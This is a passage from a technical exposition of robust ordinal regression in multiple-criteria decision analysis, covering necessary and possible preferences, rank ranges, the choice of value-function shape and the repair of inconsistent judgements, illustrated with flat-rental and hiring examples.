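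*Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) lists the conditions that the necessary and possible relations must satisfy. The necessary relation is reflexive and transitive, and the possible relation contains it. Combining a necessary preference with a possible one, in either order, gives a possible preference. Every pair must also have the connection described two paragraphs above. Giarlotta and Greco prove that these conditions are also sufficient. If two relations satisfy them, there is a set of complete rankings for which the first relation consists of the preferences shared by all the rankings and the second consists of those found in at least one. This is why the same definitions also apply to formulas that allow criteria to interact.

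Before the decision maker gives any judgements, necessary preference is the same as dominance: alternative a is necessarily preferred to b exactly when a scores at least as well as b on every criterion. If a does, no non-decreasing marginal value functions can put b ahead. If a scores lower than b on even one criterion, a value function that gives all the weight to that criterion puts b ahead, and no judgement yet excludes that function.

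Each new judgement can only remove functions from the compatible set. The necessary relation can therefore only grow, since any conclusion that held for all the functions still holds for those that remain. The possible relation can only shrink, because some conclusions may have held only for functions that were removed. The eight flats form 28 pairs, and dominance settles two of them, since B and F both dominate H. The preference for A over B raises the number of settled pairs to 6, and the preference for C over D raises it to 14.

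A new comparison adds a pair to the necessary relation only if the earlier judgements don't already imply it. A tenant who now added that G is better than H would change nothing, because every weight vector in the triangle already ranks G above H. Greco and colleagues' statement that every comparison not already settled by dominance adds at least one pair is therefore too broad.

### Best and worst ranks

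Pairwise results leave out something that most people want to know about a ranking, namely how high or low an alternative can come. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Extreme ranking analysis in robust ordinal regression*, addressed this by finding the best and the worst rank that each alternative takes across all the compatible functions. These are the results for the flats:

| Flat | Flats it necessarily beats | Best rank | Worst rank |
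|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, F, H | 1 | 4 |
| B | F, H | 2 | 6 |
| C | D, H | 3 | 6 |
| D | H | 5 | 7 |
| E | H | 1 | 7 |
| F | H | 3 | 7 |
| G | C, D, H | 2 | 4 |
| H | none | 8 | 8 |

The ranks carry information that the pairwise results do not. For example, G can never come first, even though no flat is necessarily preferred to it, because it can beat A or E but not both under the same weights. G beats A only if the commute weight is above 0.4, and it beats E only if the price weight is below 0.5. The tenant's preference for A over B requires the price weight to be more than 1.25 times the commute weight, so if the commute weight is above 0.4, the price weight must be above 0.5.

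A rank is not a linear function of the weights, so testing the corners is no longer enough. C comes third, fourth and fifth at the three corners, counting ties in its favour. Its worst rank is sixth, at the weights (0.44, 0.305, 0.255), where A, B, E, F and G are all ahead of it. Near each corner, at least one of E and F falls behind C.

The analyst therefore needs a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some of the unknowns may only be 0 or 1. For the best rank of a, the program has one such unknown, v_b, for every other alternative b:

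- Minimise the sum of all v_b.
- Require U(a) ≥ U(b) − v_b for every b.
- Keep all the constraints that define the compatible set.

Total values lie between 0 and 1, so the second line always holds when v_b is 1. When v_b is 0, it holds only if a's total value is at least as high as b's. The program therefore finds a compatible function under which the fewest alternatives have a higher total value than a, and a's best rank is one more than the number of those alternatives.

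For the worst rank, the program maximises the number of alternatives ahead of a. It uses unknowns z_b, again 0 or 1, and the constraint

U(b) ≥ U(a) + ε − (1 + ε)(1 − z_b)

If z_b is 1, U(b) must exceed U(a) by at least ε. If z_b is 0, the constraint only requires U(b) ≥ U(a) − 1, which is always true. The worst rank is one plus the maximum of the sum. Brunelli and colleagues give a similar pair of programs, but as printed, ε is on the wrong side of the inequality, so an alternative can count as a winner even if it ties or loses by up to ε. With a tiny ε, this error affects only ties and very close results, and moving ε to the other side would correct it.

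Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński also report the range of total value for each alternative. One alternative can be necessarily preferred to another even if their ranges overlap. G's weighted sum lies between 48.2 and 58.0 and C's between 47.4 and 54.4, so the ranges overlap for most of their length, but G scores higher than C under every compatible weight vector. The test for necessary preference compares the two scores under the same weights, whereas each range covers an alternative's scores under all compatible weights.

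A range of ranks also doesn't show how typical its ends are. E can come anywhere from first to seventh, but ranking first or seventh may each require quite unusual weights. Kadziński and Tervonen (2013) therefore combine the ranges with the share of the compatible set that produces each rank.

### Adding judgements in rounds

Greco and colleagues designed UTA-GMS for repeated use. The decision maker compares a few reference alternatives, and the software computes the necessary relation and displays it as a partial ranking. The decision maker then adds a judgement or objects to a conclusion, and the software recalculates. This continues until the ranking is definite enough for the decision.

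The tenant can add a judgement either way on an open pair, such as E and F, without emptying the set of compatible functions, because some of them put E ahead and others put F ahead. But if the tenant rejects a necessary preference by insisting that H is better than G, no weighted sum can reproduce all three judgements, so the tenant has to withdraw one of them or give up the weighted sum. The objection is still useful, because it shows that the tenant doesn't accept a consequence of the earlier judgements.

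The ranks can make the process much shorter. Fourteen pairs of flats are still open, but the tenant wants to rent only one flat, and only A and E can come first. The analyst should therefore ask the tenant to compare those two. Whichever one the tenant prefers will then be first under every remaining weight vector. If it is A, eleven of the 28 pairs will still be open, including E and F, but the tenant doesn't need to resolve them to choose a flat.

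Progress is slower when the aim is a full ranking. *Preference elicitation for MCDA* (Mousseau, 2008), a set of lecture slides by one of the three inventors of UTA-GMS, presents 20 alternatives, none of which dominates another, scored on five criteria. The decision maker gives three judgements, one at a time, and the marginal value functions need only be non-decreasing. The first judgement settles 6 of the 190 pairs, the second brings the total to 23 and the third to 31.

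A judgement about one pair of alternatives can also determine the order of other pairs. The first judgement puts alternative 1 ahead of alternative 2. Alternative 1 is worse on the second criterion (147 against 199.125), but its advantages on the first and fifth criteria make up for this. Alternative 9 has exactly the same disadvantage against alternative 13. Its advantages on the first and fifth criteria cover the same parts of the scales and more, and it is also better on the fourth. Any function that puts 1 ahead of 2 must therefore put 9 ahead of 13.

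The second judgement adds more pairs than the first partly because the two together settle some pairs that neither would settle alone. The first judgement limits the value of the second criterion, and the second judgement implies that part of that value outweighs a loss on the third criterion.

In the hiring case, the chief executive's ranking of the four people he met also raises the number of settled pairs, from 23 under dominance alone to 34. Nine of the eleven additional pairs come from the tie between Ferret and Frechet, which puts each of them necessarily ahead of everyone the other dominates. The other two come from the judgement that Fourny is better than Fleichman, which settles that pair and also puts Calvet ahead of Fleichman.

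After seeing this result, the chief executive decides to place Martin between the tied pair and Fourny, though he is less sure of this judgement because he hasn't met Martin. He also places El Mrabat, whom he hasn't met either, but later removes him. Greco and colleagues handle such doubts by ordering the judgements from most to least certain and computing the necessary relation after each level. New judgements can only enlarge that relation, so the relation at each level contains the previous one, and the decision maker can see how confident to be in each conclusion.

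The interviews alone support 34 pairs. The judgement about Martin adds four more, putting Martin ahead of Fourny, Fleichman and Psorgos, and Petron ahead of Psorgos. If the chief executive later interviews Martin and changes his mind, he loses these four conclusions but keeps the other 34.

None of this narrows the choice of whom to hire. Six candidates were undominated at the start, and each can still come first after Martin's inclusion, with Ferret and Frechet tied for that place. Petron, for example, comes first if a jump between 88 and 100 on human qualities accounts for nearly all the value, which UTA-GMS allows. Greco and colleagues say the process can continue until the ranking is decisive enough for the chief executive to choose, but their example stops well before that point.

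## How the allowed shape of value functions changes what follows

The hiring case ended with six candidates who could still come first, and the flats case with only two. Much of that difference comes from the assumed shape of the marginal value functions, which had to be straight lines for the tenant but only non-decreasing for the chief executive. With straight lines, the chief executive's ranking of the four people he interviewed would have settled the appointment, because Varlot scores highest under every compatible weight vector, by at least 1.4 points on the 0–100 scale. Varlot also has a score of 0 for human qualities, so the chief executive might want to know how much of this result comes from his own ranking and how much from the straight-line assumption.

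Analysts can choose from three main classes of marginal value function. If the function is linear, ten more points on a criterion add the same value anywhere on the scale. If it is piecewise linear, the added value can differ between pieces, but the analyst decides where the pieces join. A function that only has to be non-decreasing can rise slowly, stay flat or jump. *A preference learning framework for multiple criteria sorting* (2019) handles all three in one set of formulas and adds splines, smooth curves built from polynomial pieces. *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) also uses polynomials, in place of the straight pieces in UTA.

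### A function that reverses a conclusion

Under a weighted sum, the tenant's two judgements (A is better than B, and C is better than D) make G necessarily preferred to H. Suppose instead that a price score of at least 70 is worth 0.5, a commute score of at least 55 is worth 0.3, a space score of at least 40 is worth 0.2, and lower scores are worth nothing.

| Flat | Price | Commute | Space | Total |
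|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This function is consistent with both judgements, but it ranks H above G. G scores higher on price (60 against 40) and commute (50 against 40), but neither difference crosses a threshold. H scores higher on space (50 against 30), and that difference crosses one.

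Jumps this sharp are unusual, but the idea behind them is common. For example, someone with a fixed budget may see little difference between two rents that are both too high.

Most of the other conclusions no longer follow either. The two judgements settled 14 of the 28 pairs under a weighted sum, but they settle only 5 if any non-decreasing functions are allowed. Two of the five are cases of dominance (B and F over H), and two are the tenant's own statements. The fifth, A over H, follows because A is better than B and B dominates H. Only A and E could come first under a weighted sum, but now C, F and G can too. For example, if price contributes 0.55 from 45 up, commute contributes 0.45 from 55 up, and both contribute nothing below those levels, C gets a value of 1 and no other flat gets more than 0.55.

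### How many pieces?

Piecewise-linear functions lie between the two extremes, and one might expect the conclusions to disappear gradually as the number of pieces grows. The flats behave less neatly:

| Shape of the marginal value functions | Settled pairs | G over H | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 14 | necessary | necessary |
| Two equal pieces | 6 | necessary | open |
| Three equal pieces | 6 | open | necessary |
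| Any non-decreasing function | 5 | open | open |

Adding a single breakpoint removes eight of the fourteen conclusions. Moving from two pieces to three removes one more and restores another, because functions that bend only at 33.3 and 66.7 do not include those that bend at 50.

With a bend at 50, the value function for price can be flat above 50, which makes A's score of 80 worth no more than D's 60. With bends at 33.3 and 66.7, A's 80 is always worth more than D's 60. Since A is better than B, the function must rise somewhere between 40 and 80, and any function with these bends that does so also rises between 60 and 80. That rise is always large enough to keep A ahead of D.

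With three pieces, G over H does not follow, because price can gain all its value in the top third of the scale while commute and space gain all of theirs in the bottom third. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, H then scores 0.50 and G scores 0.48, and both of the tenant's judgements still hold.

So an analyst who chose two pieces would tell the tenant that G is certainly better than H, while one who chose three would say the question is open. Nothing the tenant has said shows which number of pieces is right. Greco and colleagues made this objection in 2008, when they called the choice of breakpoints "arbitrary and restrictive".

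### The price of generality

*Preference inference with general additive value models and holistic pair-wise statements* (Spliet and Tervonen, 2014) examines the drawback of dropping the breakpoints. It considers when one preference follows from others if the marginal value functions only have to be non-decreasing.

For a single statement, they give a necessary and sufficient condition. Suppose the decision maker has said only that a is better than b, and x does not dominate y. Then x is necessarily preferred to y exactly when x's advantages over y cover every stretch of a scale on which a is ahead of b, and every stretch on which y is ahead of x lies inside one on which b is ahead of a. For example, if the tenant has said that A is better than B, then A is necessarily preferred to H. A has the same price advantage over H as over B, from 40 to 80, and its commute disadvantage against H, from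 20 to 40, lies within the one against B, from 20 to 70, that the tenant has already accepted.

With several statements, a gain in one can cancel a loss in another. Two new flats score (80, 60, 30) and (40, 70, 60) on price, commute and space. A over B means that going from 40 to 80 on price outweighs going from 20 to 70 on commute. C over D means that going from 20 to 60 on commute outweighs going from 30 to 60 on space. Only together do these statements imply that the first new flat is better, because its price advantage then outweighs its disadvantage in space and the remaining commute difference from 60 to 70 combined.

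For cases with several pairwise statements, Spliet and Tervonen give sufficient conditions that may miss some inferences but missed none in their computational experiments. They conclude that analyses with fully general value functions are "unlikely to be useful by themselves" when the decision maker supplies only pairwise statements.

*Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) gives an exact condition for any number of statements. A preference is necessary if and only if one can build it by adding up non-negative multiples of the statements and pure improvements. The paper also shows why so few new pairs qualify. The scores in the decision maker's statements divide each scale into intervals. Because all the value of an interval may lie in any part of it, an advantage that covers only part of an interval counts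 for nothing, while a disadvantage that covers only part counts in full. A disadvantage that extends beyond the scores in the statements rules out a necessary preference. E is therefore not necessarily preferred to H, because E scores 20 for space and the tenant has never compared flats that score below 30 for space.

The worked cases support Spliet and Tervonen's pessimism. In Mousseau's example with 20 alternatives, three judgements settled 31 of 190 pairs, and in the hiring case, ranking four people ruled out none of the undominated candidates. More comparisons help, but each tends to settle only similar pairs, so a full ranking could take a great many.

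This doesn't justify the arbitrary breakpoints, though. The 2008 objection is that a restricted class produces conclusions the decision maker never endorsed, as Varlot's appointment would illustrate. Spliet and Tervonen object that the unrestricted class produces too few conclusions to act on. Both objections are correct. The unrestricted class is most useful as a check, because a conclusion that holds across the whole class cannot depend on the shape of the curves. To draw more conclusions, the analyst needs some information about shape, and it is better to get it from the decision maker than from the software's default settings.

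Not all researchers have adopted the 2008 approach. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) describes piecewise-linear functions with few breakpoints as particularly useful for practical decisions, and Auriau and colleagues also assume piecewise-linear functions.

A more flexible class of value functions can reproduce more sets of judgements. A tenant who insists that H is better than G contradicts the earlier judgements under a weighted sum, but not if the curves may have steps. *An empirical comparison of the expressiveness of the additive value function* (Pirlot, Schmitz and Meyer, 2010) tested whether a weighted sum, a function with two or three pieces per criterion, or a general additive function could represent randomly drawn rankings. *Expressiveness and robustness measures for the evaluation of an additive value function* (Kadziński,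 Ghaderi and colleagues, 2017) compared this ability with the robustness of the resulting recommendation. When one class contains another, its extra functions may make more sets of judgements representable, but they may weaken and can never strengthen the conclusions that follow from a given set.

### Explaining a conclusion by swaps

A necessary preference is hard to explain to the person whose preferences it is meant to describe, because it depends on a whole set of functions. The sum of multiples used earlier to prove G over H is a valid argument, but few tenants would want it as an explanation. Belahcene and colleagues instead look for a chain of imaginary alternatives that leads from the better option to the worse one. Each step either makes the alternative worse outright or is a *preference swap*, which gives up something on one criterion for a smaller benefit on another.

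Under a weighted sum, two swaps lead from G to H:

- Start from G, with scores (60, 50, 30). Give up 20 points on price for 25 on commute, which gives (40, 75, 30). This is a change for the worse, since the tenant's preference for A over B means that 40 points on price outweigh 50 on commute.
- Give up 35 points on commute for 20 on space, which gives (40, 40, 50), or H. This is also a change for the worse. The preference for C over D means that 40 points on commute outweigh 30 on space, and 10 on price as well.

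The tenant can check each step separately without hearing about weights. If a step looks wrong, the tenant knows which trade-off to dispute.

The scaling in these steps (if 40 outweighs 50, then 20 outweighs 25) works only because the functions are straight lines. Belahcene and colleagues allow any non-decreasing functions. In their example, someone is choosing between two offices to rent. One has a 45-minute commute, no gym and 450 m² of space, and costs €5,000. The other has a 15-minute commute, a gym and 180 m², and costs €12,500. The person has made three comparisons between other offices, which have only two possible values on each criterion: 15 or 50 minutes, gym or no gym, 400 or 200 m², and €5,000 or €12,000.

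Two of the comparisons together imply that the lower cost outweighs the shorter commute. In the third, a short commute and a large office together are worth at least as much as a gym and a low cost. Since the low cost is worth at least as much as the short commute, the large office must be worth at least as much as the gym. The explanation now takes only two steps: moving from the first office to one with a 15-minute commute that costs €12,500 is a bad exchange, and so is then giving up 270 m² for a gym.

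Such a chain doesn't always exist. The third comparison also implies that an office with a short commute, a gym and 400 m² is better than one whose only advantage is its low cost. But none of these three benefits necessarily outweighs the saving alone, so no swap between two criteria can explain the preference. One would have to trade several criteria at once, which is harder to judge.

Chains can also become too long to be useful. Belahcene and colleagues prove that with three criteria there is no upper limit on the length of the shortest chain. Their proof uses an example in which small gains on the first criterion must alternately offset small losses on the second and the third. If the statements use only two levels per criterion, as in the office example, and a chain exists, the shortest one is no longer than half the number of criteria plus two. If each of these two-level statements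 also involves only two criteria, every necessary preference has a chain. They left the question of whether people find these explanations convincing to later research.

### Comparing strengths of preference

People can often say more than which of two alternatives they prefer. Figueira, Greco and Slowinski (2007), in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, observed that decision makers often volunteer that one preference, say for a over b, is at least as strong as another, for c over d. Their method, GRIP, brings such remarks into UTA-GMS through the constraint mentioned earlier:

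U(a) − U(b) ≥ U(c) − U(d)

The decision maker can make the same kind of comparison on a single criterion i, which adds the constraint u_i(a) − u_i(b) ≥ u_i(c) − u_i(d). Both constraints are linear, so the programs for necessary and possible preference work as before. GRIP also produces the comparisons of preference strength that hold for all compatible functions and those that hold for at least one.

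Suppose the tenant adds that the preference for A over B is at least as strong as the preference for C over D. Under a weighted sum this means 50w₁ + 30w₃ ≥ 90w₂, which removes 36% of the compatible set. A is now necessarily preferred to C and G, which leaves E as the only flat that could still rank above A. The number of settled pairs rises from 14 to 16.

If the functions only have to be non-decreasing, however, the same statement settles no further pair. It restricts the exchange between criteria but leaves the curves free to put all their value in awkward places. Comparisons on a single criterion do better here. Say the tenant makes two:

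- On price, going from 60 to 80 is worth at least as much as going from 40 to 50.
- On space, going from 30 to 50 is worth at least as much as going from 50 to 60.

Neither comparison is demanding for the tenant, since each sets a 20-point step against a 10-point one. Together they restore the conclusion that A is better than D. A is ahead of D by the step from 60 to 80 on price and behind by the step from 50 to 60 on space. By the second comparison, that space step is worth at most half as much as going from 30 to 60 on space. The original two judgements imply that going from 30 to 60 on space is worth less than the price steps from 40 to 50 and from 60 to 80 combined, and by the first comparison, this sum is at most twice the value of the step from 60 to 80. The space step from 50 to 60 is therefore worth less than A's advantage on price.

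The two extra statements add only one conclusion. If the tenant also said that every ten-point step on a criterion is worth the same, all 14 conclusions would return, because each value function would then follow a straight line at the scores that occur among the flats. An ordinary weighted sum assumes these equal steps without the tenant having stated them.

Figueira and colleagues stress that the decision maker need only make the comparisons he or she is sure of. They contrast this with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare all the alternatives and criteria in pairs on a fixed numerical scale.

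Statements about strength of preference are harder to interpret than ordinary preferences. The tenant can show a preference for A over B by renting A, but no single choice shows that this preference is stronger than another. A claim about strength on one criterion can at least be tested. If going from 60 to 80 on price is worth more than going from 40 to 50, it should make up for a larger loss on commute. The indirect methods were supposed to avoid such trade-off questions, although here the analyst would need them only for checking.

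### Blank cards

GRIP records only that one gap is at least as large as another, while the deck-of-cards method also records how much larger it is. As *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* explains, the decision maker gets one card for each reference alternative, orders the cards from worst to best and places blank cards between neighbours. More blank cards mean a larger difference in value, and neighbours with no blank card between them still differ by the smallest amount. The decision maker also places blank cards between the worst reference alternative and an imaginary one with a value of zero.

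If e blank cards separate two neighbours, the gap between them is e + 1 units. Adding up the gaps from zero gives each reference alternative a number ν(a). A linear program then finds a value function U and a constant k, the value of one unit, that minimise the sum of the deviations between U(a) and k × ν(a) while keeping the decision maker's ranking.

A small example has four regions with scores for circular economy, innovation and smart specialisation (a region's focus on its own economic strengths):

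| Region | Circular economy | Innovation | Specialisation | Blank cards below it | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| R2 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 5 | 15 |
| R3 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 2 | 9 |
| R4 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 6 |

For a weighted sum, the program finds the weights 0.471, 0.176 and 0.353, with k = 4.902. The first three regions fit exactly. R4 gets 30.6 points instead of the 29.4 implied by its cards, so the total error is about 1.2 points on a scale of 100.

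The blank cards provide nearly all the information about the weights here. The ranking of the four regions alone is compatible with 84% of all weight vectors, since R1 dominates R3 and R4, and both R2 and R3 dominate R4. The cards add the condition that R2's lead over R3 is exactly twice R3's lead over R4, and similar conditions on the other gaps. This gives four equations for three unknowns (two free weights and the constant k), which is why a small error remains.

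The original method treats the number of blank cards as exact, though few people could justify choosing five rather than six, and it returns a single value function even if others fit almost as well. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* lets the decision maker give an imprecise number of cards, such as between four and six. The analyst then keeps every value function whose total error exceeds the minimum by no more than some allowance, and derives necessary and possible preferences from all of them. The analyst again chooses the allowance, and a larger one admits more functions and so leaves fewer necessary preferences.

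## What happens when the judgements contradict each other

The tenant now compares two more flats. L scores 30 for price, 70 for commute and 40 for space, M scores 60, 40 and 40, and the tenant prefers L. They score the same for space, so in a weighted sum L's 30-point advantage on commute must outweigh M's 30-point advantage on price, which requires w₂ > w₁. But the preference for A over B requires w₁ > 1.25w₂. No weights meet both conditions, so the compatible set is empty, and necessary and possible preference no longer mean anything.

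The step function that earlier put H ahead of G agrees with all three of the tenant's judgements, so the tenant has not necessarily made a mistake. A much gentler function also agrees with them. In it, price contributes nothing up to a score of 50, and then its contribution rises in a straight line to 0.5. The contribution of commute rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.5, and space has no weight.

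| Flat | Step function | One bend in price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A tenant who can't afford any flat that scores below 50 for price might well have preferences like these. Most of the increase from 30 to 60 is then between rents the tenant can't afford, whereas going from 40 to 80 brings a large saving. The three judgements are inconsistent only if every point on price has the same value, which the tenant never said.

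### Why no function may fit

Greco and colleagues list several possible causes of an empty set. The decision maker may have made a mistake, such as preferring H to B although B dominates H. The preferences may be unstable, so that Friday's answer contradicts Monday's. The decision maker may have a criterion in mind that the analyst left out (perhaps L has a balcony). Or the preferences may be stable, but the chosen formula can't represent them.

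The right response to a contradiction depends on its cause. The decision maker should correct a slip and rethink an unstable preference, while the analyst should add a missing criterion or change an unsuitable formula. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, suggest a way to tell a misjudgement from an inflexible model. Decision makers who have misjudged something will agree to reconsider it, while those whose preferences the model can't express will stand by their original judgement.

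The analyst can also narrow down the cause by relaxing the assumptions one at a time:

- If the judgements go round in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), no scoring rule of any kind can reproduce them. If they contradict dominance, no rule can do so in which a higher score never hurts.
- If neither is the case but no additive value function fits, the criteria may interact or one may be missing, although a slip can have the same effect.
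- If an additive value function fits but no weighted sum does, as with the three judgements about flats, the straight lines may be the problem.

The last result does not prove that the tenant was right. Someone who misread the advertisement for L could have given the same three answers, and the curved function would fit them just as well. Allowing curves also means that fewer conclusions can be drawn about the other flats.

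Adding a criterion is even more permissive, because any set of strict preferences without a cycle becomes consistent if the analyst adds one criterion on which each preferred flat scores higher than the one it was preferred to. The analyst therefore needs a better reason to add the balcony than that it makes the linear program solvable. The tenant should be able to name the balcony before the analyst goes looking for it.

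### Allowing a limited amount of error

Suppose the tenant stands by all three judgements and the analyst wants to keep the weighted sum. Greco and colleagues then bring back the error terms from UTA, which can raise or lower the value of each reference alternative. The steps are:

- Find F*, the smallest total error with which the corrected values reproduce every judgement.
- Choose a cap δ somewhat larger than F*, and admit every value function that needs a total error of no more than δ.
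- Compute necessary and possible preferences over this larger set, using the uncorrected values.

For the flats, F* is 0.024, achieved by the weights (15/38, 12/38, 11/38) at one corner of the original triangle. With these weights, A ties with B, C ties with D, and M is 2.4 points ahead of L on the 0–100 scale.

With a cap of 0.03, every admissible weight vector puts M ahead of L, so M is "necessarily preferred" to L, although the tenant said the opposite. The pairs A–B and C–D are both open. With a cap of 0.04, all three pairs are open. Greco and colleagues acknowledge that the results will fail to restore at least one of the original comparisons. Here they restore none at either cap, and at 0.03 they reverse one. An analyst who uses this method should at least show the decision maker which of the original comparisons the results reverse or leave open.

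The cap is also hard to choose, because it limits a sum of errors in units that mean nothing to the tenant. A plain sum also treats one error of 0.03 as equal to three errors of 0.01. *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compared the plain sum with a sum of squared errors for sorting problems, in which the decision maker assigns alternatives to ordered categories instead of comparing them in pairs. With 20 correctly labelled universities from the QS rankings as examples, squaring the errors improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average. When 10% of the examples were wrong by two or more categories, squaring reduced accuracy by up to 9.2 points, because it gives the largest errors the most influence. A compromise that squares small errors but not large ones stayed within about a point of the better method in both situations.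 So the best way to measure error depends on whether the decision maker makes gross mistakes, which the analyst usually doesn't know beforehand.

### Finding which judgements to drop

The analyst can instead look for a few judgements whose removal makes the rest consistent. Greco and colleagues use a mixed-integer program for this, with one unknown v for each judgement that can only be 0 or 1. The constraint for "a is better than b" becomes

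U(a) − U(b) + M·v ≥ ε

where M is a number somewhat larger than 1. If v is 0, the judgement applies as before. If v is 1, the constraint always holds, because total values lie between 0 and 1, and the judgement is in effect gone. A tie needs two such inequalities, one in each direction, with the same v. The program minimises the sum of all the v's, which is the number of judgements dropped.

There may be several smallest sets, so the analyst solves the program repeatedly. If the first solution drops the f* judgements in a set S₁, the next program adds the constraint that the v's in S₁ sum to at most f* − 1. This rules out dropping all of S₁ again. The analyst continues until the program has no solution.

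For the flats, the first solution drops one judgement, say L over M. The extra constraint then forces the program to keep that judgement, so the second solution drops A over B instead. When the program must keep both, there is no third solution, because dropping C over D does not resolve the contradiction.

Each solution withdraws one judgement, but they lead to different flats. If the tenant withdraws L over M, the original triangle returns, and only A or E can come first. If the tenant withdraws A over B, every remaining set of weights gives commute more weight than price, and B always comes first. The program finds the conflict but provides no reason to prefer either solution.

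In *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*, Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2003) developed this procedure for decision makers who add one statement at a time. Withdrawing the newest statement always restores consistency, so they look for other sets of statements that could be withdrawn instead. In their small worked example, an eighth constraint contradicts the seven before it. Consistency can be restored by dropping the eighth, the first and second, the second and third, or the third to the sixth together. They list the larger sets as well as the smallest because a decision maker may prefer to give up two unimportant statements rather than one important one. They insist that the decision maker should make this choice.

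They also give a method that needs only ordinary linear programs and shows more clearly where the conflict lies. It keeps the old statements and makes the new one as nearly true as possible. In the tenant's triangle, L trails M by at least 2.4 points, and the gap is smallest at the corner where A ties with B and C ties with D. For L to get ahead, the tenant must drop at least one of two judgements, A over B or C over D. Dropping A over B is enough to let L lead. If the tenant drops only C over D, L can at best draw level with M, and only if price and commute both have zero weight.

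The decision maker can weaken a statement instead of dropping it. Weakening L over M to a tie would not help here, because equal weights for price and commute still contradict A over B. Saying that L is at most 3 points worse than M would be consistent, but few tenants could explain what a difference of 3 points means. Weakening works better in sorting, where a person who placed an alternative in category 5 can allow category 4 as well. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira give an example with eleven such judgements about alternatives scored on seven criteria. Their solution that removes the fewest constraints widens five of the eleven judgements.

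### The sales manager example

Greco and colleagues illustrate the repair of contradictions with the farm tool company. The chief executive adds Martin and El Mrabat to his ranking, which becomes Ferret and Frechet tied, then Martin, then Fourny and El Mrabat tied, then Fleichman. They report that no additive value function fits this ranking, because the two ties are incompatible, so the chief executive removes El Mrabat again.

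The scores printed in the paper contradict this report. These marginal values reproduce the entire ranking:

| Candidate | Sales management | International experience | Human qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Frechet | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Martin | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Fourny | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| El Mrabat | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fleichman | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

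A higher score on a criterion never gets a lower marginal value. A perfect score is worth 0.45 for sales management, 0.20 for international experience and 0.35 for human qualities, which add up to 1. The function therefore meets all the conditions of UTA-GMS, and the 0–1 program should have found no judgements to drop.

A weighted sum, however, would give exactly the reported diagnosis. The tie between Ferret and Frechet makes the weight of sales management about 2.4 times that of human qualities. Fourny is 7 points ahead of El Mrabat on sales management, 13 ahead on international experience and only 2 behind on human qualities, so they can't tie with those weights. Without El Mrabat, a weighted sum can just about reproduce the rest of the ranking. This may be how the error arose, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. A score may also have been misprinted, since the text mentions 17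 candidates and the table lists 15. The 2005 working paper by Greco and colleagues has the same scores and makes the same claim.

The repair removed some conclusions that the chief executive could have drawn. Bassama and Smith both dominate El Mrabat, so if El Mrabat ties with Fourny, they must be at least as good as Fourny and better than Fleichman. Neither conclusion follows from the ranking without El Mrabat. The repair procedure is sound, but it was unnecessary here under the stated method.

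### Using the decision maker's confidence

The chief executive chose to remove the judgement about El Mrabat because he was unsure about him. The analyst can build such doubts into the search from the start. When Greco and colleagues add judgements level by level, they stop at the last level that still leaves a compatible function. This is simple, but it can discard judgements that caused no conflict. El Mrabat and Martin were both on the second level, so if the judgement about El Mrabat had caused a clash, the judgement about Martin would have been removed too.

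Mousseau, Dias and Figueira instead order possible repairs by how confident the decision maker is in each judgement. In one version, the analyst first lists the repairs that involve only the least certain judgements, then those that also involve the next level, and so on. In their example of eleven judgements, the smallest repair affects the one judgement the decision maker is absolutely confident about, so it is listed after five larger repairs that leave that judgement unchanged.

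The drawback of this order is that it puts a repair that drops ten doubtful judgements ahead of one that drops a single firm judgement. In the second version, each dropped judgement adds a penalty that depends on its confidence level, and the analyst ranks the repairs by total penalty. The analyst can then trade off the number of dropped judgements against their certainty, but the decision maker has to put numbers on confidence, even though they gave overall judgements to avoid putting numbers on weights.

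Confidence helps identify slips, but it is a poor guide to whether the formula is wrong. The tenant might have visited all four flats and be equally certain of preferring A to B and L to M. Then neither version favours one repair over the other, and the analyst has good reason to question the straight lines.

### Bayesian ordinal regression

All these remedies still classify each value function as either admissible or not. *Bayesian ordinal regression for multiple criteria choice and ranking* (Ru, Liu and colleagues, 2022) instead assigns a probability to every value function, including those that contradict some of the answers. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how probable each function is before any answers are given. Bayes' rule then uses the answers to turn the prior into a posterior distribution, where functions that explain the answers well are more probable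 than before.

*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* sets out a model of this kind in full. The probability that a decision maker with value function U prefers a to b follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a over b) = exp(U(a)) / [exp(U(a)) + exp(U(b))]

If a and b have equal values, the probability that a person prefers a to b is one half, and it rises as a's value increases relative to b's. In this model, people therefore make more mistakes when two alternatives are close in value. Assuming the answers are independent given the value function U, the probability of a whole set of answers is the product of their separate probabilities.

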